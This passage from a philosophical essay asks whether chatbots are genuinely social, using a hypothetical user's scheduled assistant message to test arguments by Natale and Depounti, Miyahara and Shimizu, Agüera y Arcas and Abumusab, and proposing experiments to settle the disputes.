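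Natale and Depounti add that the appearance need not be human or even pleasant. Some users like talking to a machine because it is a machine, and some programmers have made chatbots rude to make them more believable.

They argue that such systems always involve deception, though it is not always harmful, and they call it banal because users hardly notice it. It is meant to give users a sense of presence and continuity, and it does not require them to mistake the machine for a human. But if Nadia knows exactly how the note and the timer produced the message, and answers it anyway, it is hard to say what she has been deceived about. Calling every invitation to respond socially a deception would also mean that novelists deceive their readers.

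Natale and Depounti base their stronger claim, that these systems have only the appearance of sociability, on how developers model it. Because developers work from observable behaviour, they leave out empathy, which involves sharing another person's feelings. Yet children also learn a good deal about sociability from what they can observe. A system's design may explain why its behaviour looks social, but finding out whether there is more than the appearance requires evidence about the system itself.

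If Nadia's answer changed what the assistant did out of her sight, that would be evidence that the exchange was more than an impression of conversation. Suppose she writes that the interview exhausted her, and the assistant holds back its less urgent notifications until morning without telling her. A designer interested only in appearances would have little reason to build this feature, though it would not establish empathy.

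In *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, Miyahara and Shimizu treat telling the two apart as a skill that people need to learn. The first of its two parts is to step back from direct social perception, the ability to see intentions and feelings at a glance. When someone with an armful of boxes pushes at a door handle with her elbow, anyone can see that she wants to open the door. Nadia may see concern in the message just as quickly. For most of history, trusting such impressions carried little risk.

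The second part is to look at what came before the chatbot's reply, such as Lemoine's leading questions to LaMDA. Miyahara and Shimizu also describe Janelle Shane asking GPT-3 what it was like to be a squirrel, and GPT-3 answering that being a squirrel was very exciting. Nobody takes this as evidence that GPT-3 is a squirrel. Miyahara and Shimizu conclude more generally that chatbots only respond to prompts.

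The message Nadia received challenges this lesson, because she gave the assistant no prompt on Thursday. She can trace the message to her remark on Monday, the stored note and the timer. But a friend's question would also trace back to her remark, so an earlier cause is not enough to show that a question is artificial. The squirrel exchange is revealing because GPT-3 would probably have said it was just as happy being a lighthouse. Nadia similarly needs to know how the assistant would have behaved in other circumstances. If it asks the same question after every calendar entry, it will eventually ask someone how their grandmother's funeral went, even though the question is unsuitable there.

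Miyahara and Shimizu argue that ignoring a chatbot's requests doesn't show a lack of compassion. Some philosophers hold that kicking a robot shows cruelty even if the robot feels nothing, and one might think the same reasoning applies to ignoring a chatbot. Following Aristotle, Miyahara and Shimizu reply that a virtue can be taken too far, and that someone who responds to any string of words that sounds like a plea has taken compassion too far. Nadia would be unkind to ignore a friend who asked about her interview, but she could ignore the assistant's question without showing any fault of character. They also doubt that habits formed with chatbots carry over to people, partly because the evidence for similar claims about violent video games is mixed.

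### When an "it" becomes a "who"

Being able to tell genuine from artificial sociability is useful only if there is a difference to detect. Agüera y Arcas, who talked at length to LaMDA, denies that there is an objective difference. He argues that people can understand another being's inner state only through interaction, so there can be no objective answer to when an "it" becomes a "who".

When LaMDA named Crete as its favourite island, he called this "bullshitting" and explained that its trainers had encouraged this by rewarding specific answers. But he thought that keeping such answers consistent mattered, because people trust those whose words and actions fit together. Consistency also involves mutual modelling, since a speaker who wants to seem consistent has to keep track of what the listener remembers.

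As evidence, Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA a story in which Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and Bob secretly moves them under a cushion. Asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA said the drawer, so its answer took account of what Alice did not know. He contrasts LaMDA with the weather in a mountain pass, which people may treat as if it had a will but which has no model of them.

The message to Nadia suggests a simple model of her, as someone who has had an interview and may want to talk about it. "I know I asked you this after the last one" would suggest a fuller model, because it takes account of what she remembers about the assistant. Agüera y Arcas also observed that time did not really exist for language models, only turns in strict alternation, as in chess, but a scheduler breaks this alternation.

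Agüera y Arcas's argument has two weak steps. First, a question can have a definite answer even if nobody can find it out. There was a definite number of people in a London street at noon on some day in 1350, though nobody will ever know it. Second, researchers can study a language model by measuring and altering what happens inside it, as well as by interacting with it. He replies that LaMDA's whole program would fit in a few hundred lines of code, and that reading them does not make its conversation less mysterious. But measuring a model's activations during a conversation reveals much more than reading the program does. If such measurements predicted how a system treats people better than talking to it did, his case would be considerably weaker.

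He is more convincing when he proposes that people stop talking about "fake understanding" until they can distinguish it from the real kind. Teachers test understanding all the time, but he admits that nobody knows how to test whether another being's feelings are real. He suggests that many people will decide the relationship matters more than the answer. Parents do love teenagers who show no sign of loving them back, but this shows only that Nadia could care about the assistant, which was never in doubt.

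The change from "it" to "who" might also be gradual. *Can Large Language Models as Chatbots be Social Agents?* (Abumusab, 2023) proposes two scales. One measures agency and runs from a bacterium to an adult human. The other measures social agency, which dogs and babies have to a lesser degree than most adults. Minimal agency is probably not enough for social agency, but Abumusab argues that chatbots have much more agency than a bacterium, including intentions and goals.

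Abumusab does not extend this to every use of a language model. A model that writes advertisements is not a social agent and may not be an agent at all. Suppose the same model drafts Nadia's cover letter in the morning and asks about her interview in the evening. In his view, only the second use could involve social agency, although the model's parameters are the same in both. Social agency would then belong to the whole arrangement, including the note and the timer.

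A single scale has trouble with creatures that are good at different things. A dog seeks company all day but cannot ask about an interview, while the assistant can ask but may seek nothing. Suppose the dog scores 9 out of 10 for seeking company and 1 for language, and the assistant scores 2 and 9. If seeking company has weight *w* and language has the remaining weight, their totals are

dog: 9*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 8*w*

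assistant: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

The dog is the more social agent when *w* is above 8/15 (about 53%), and the assistant is when *w* is below that. The scores are invented, but even real measurements of dogs and assistants would not determine the weight. If sociability is a disposition to seek and keep company, the weight on seeking company should be high.

Abumusab's claim that chatbots have goals is easier to test. Something with a goal usually tries another way when the first fails. If Nadia answers the question with a remark about the rain, an assistant whose goal is to find out about the interview should ask about it again in different words. If it chats about the rain and never mentions the interview again, its goal was probably only to send a message.

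### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

We can test whether a dispute is about a word by describing the case without it. Without the word "conversation", Denis and Fenoglio agree about nearly everything that happens to Nadia. The assistant's message affects her reply, her reply affects its next message, and the assistant takes on no responsibility of the human kind. Denis calls this a real but unequal conversation. Fenoglio calls it communication in which the assistant doesn't take part in giving and asking for reasons. A complete log of the assistant's activity would give neither of them a reason to change his mind.

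People who are told they are having a conversation with an assistant may expect someone to be responsible for the other half of it. That is a good reason to explain the word "conversation" carefully, but their expectation is not evidence about the assistant itself.

Other disagreements would remain whatever words people used, and experiments could help to settle them:

| Question | Whose claim it tests | A possible experiment |
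|---|---|---|
| Do people believe that someone asked, or do they play along? | Mallory; Natale and Depounti | Explain the note and the timer to users, then see who is surprised and who still answers |
| Does the message respond to Nadia's situation or just to a date? | Miyahara and Shimizu | Change the note to a cancelled interview or a funeral, and compare the messages |
| Does the assistant pursue an answer? | Abumusab | Reply off topic, with no instruction telling the assistant to ask again |
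| Does it track what Nadia knows? | Agüera y Arcas | Tell it that its first message never reached her, and see whether the next one allows for this |

The answers might differ from one product to another, and a software update could change them overnight.

Experiments can also examine what a system says about itself. Suppose the assistant writes that it had been wondering how the interview went. Fenoglio describes work by Lindsey, who inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it. The models could do so only to a limited extent and very unreliably. A similar experiment could test whether the remark about wondering depends on any internal state related to the interview. It could not show that the state felt like curiosity, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

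Accountability depends partly on what people decide. If the assistant promises to remind Nadia about a second interview and doesn't, a law could make the company compensate her. The promise would then bind the company, but not the assistant. Making the assistant itself accountable would require institutions that could enforce its promises against it, and people would have to decide whether they wanted such institutions.
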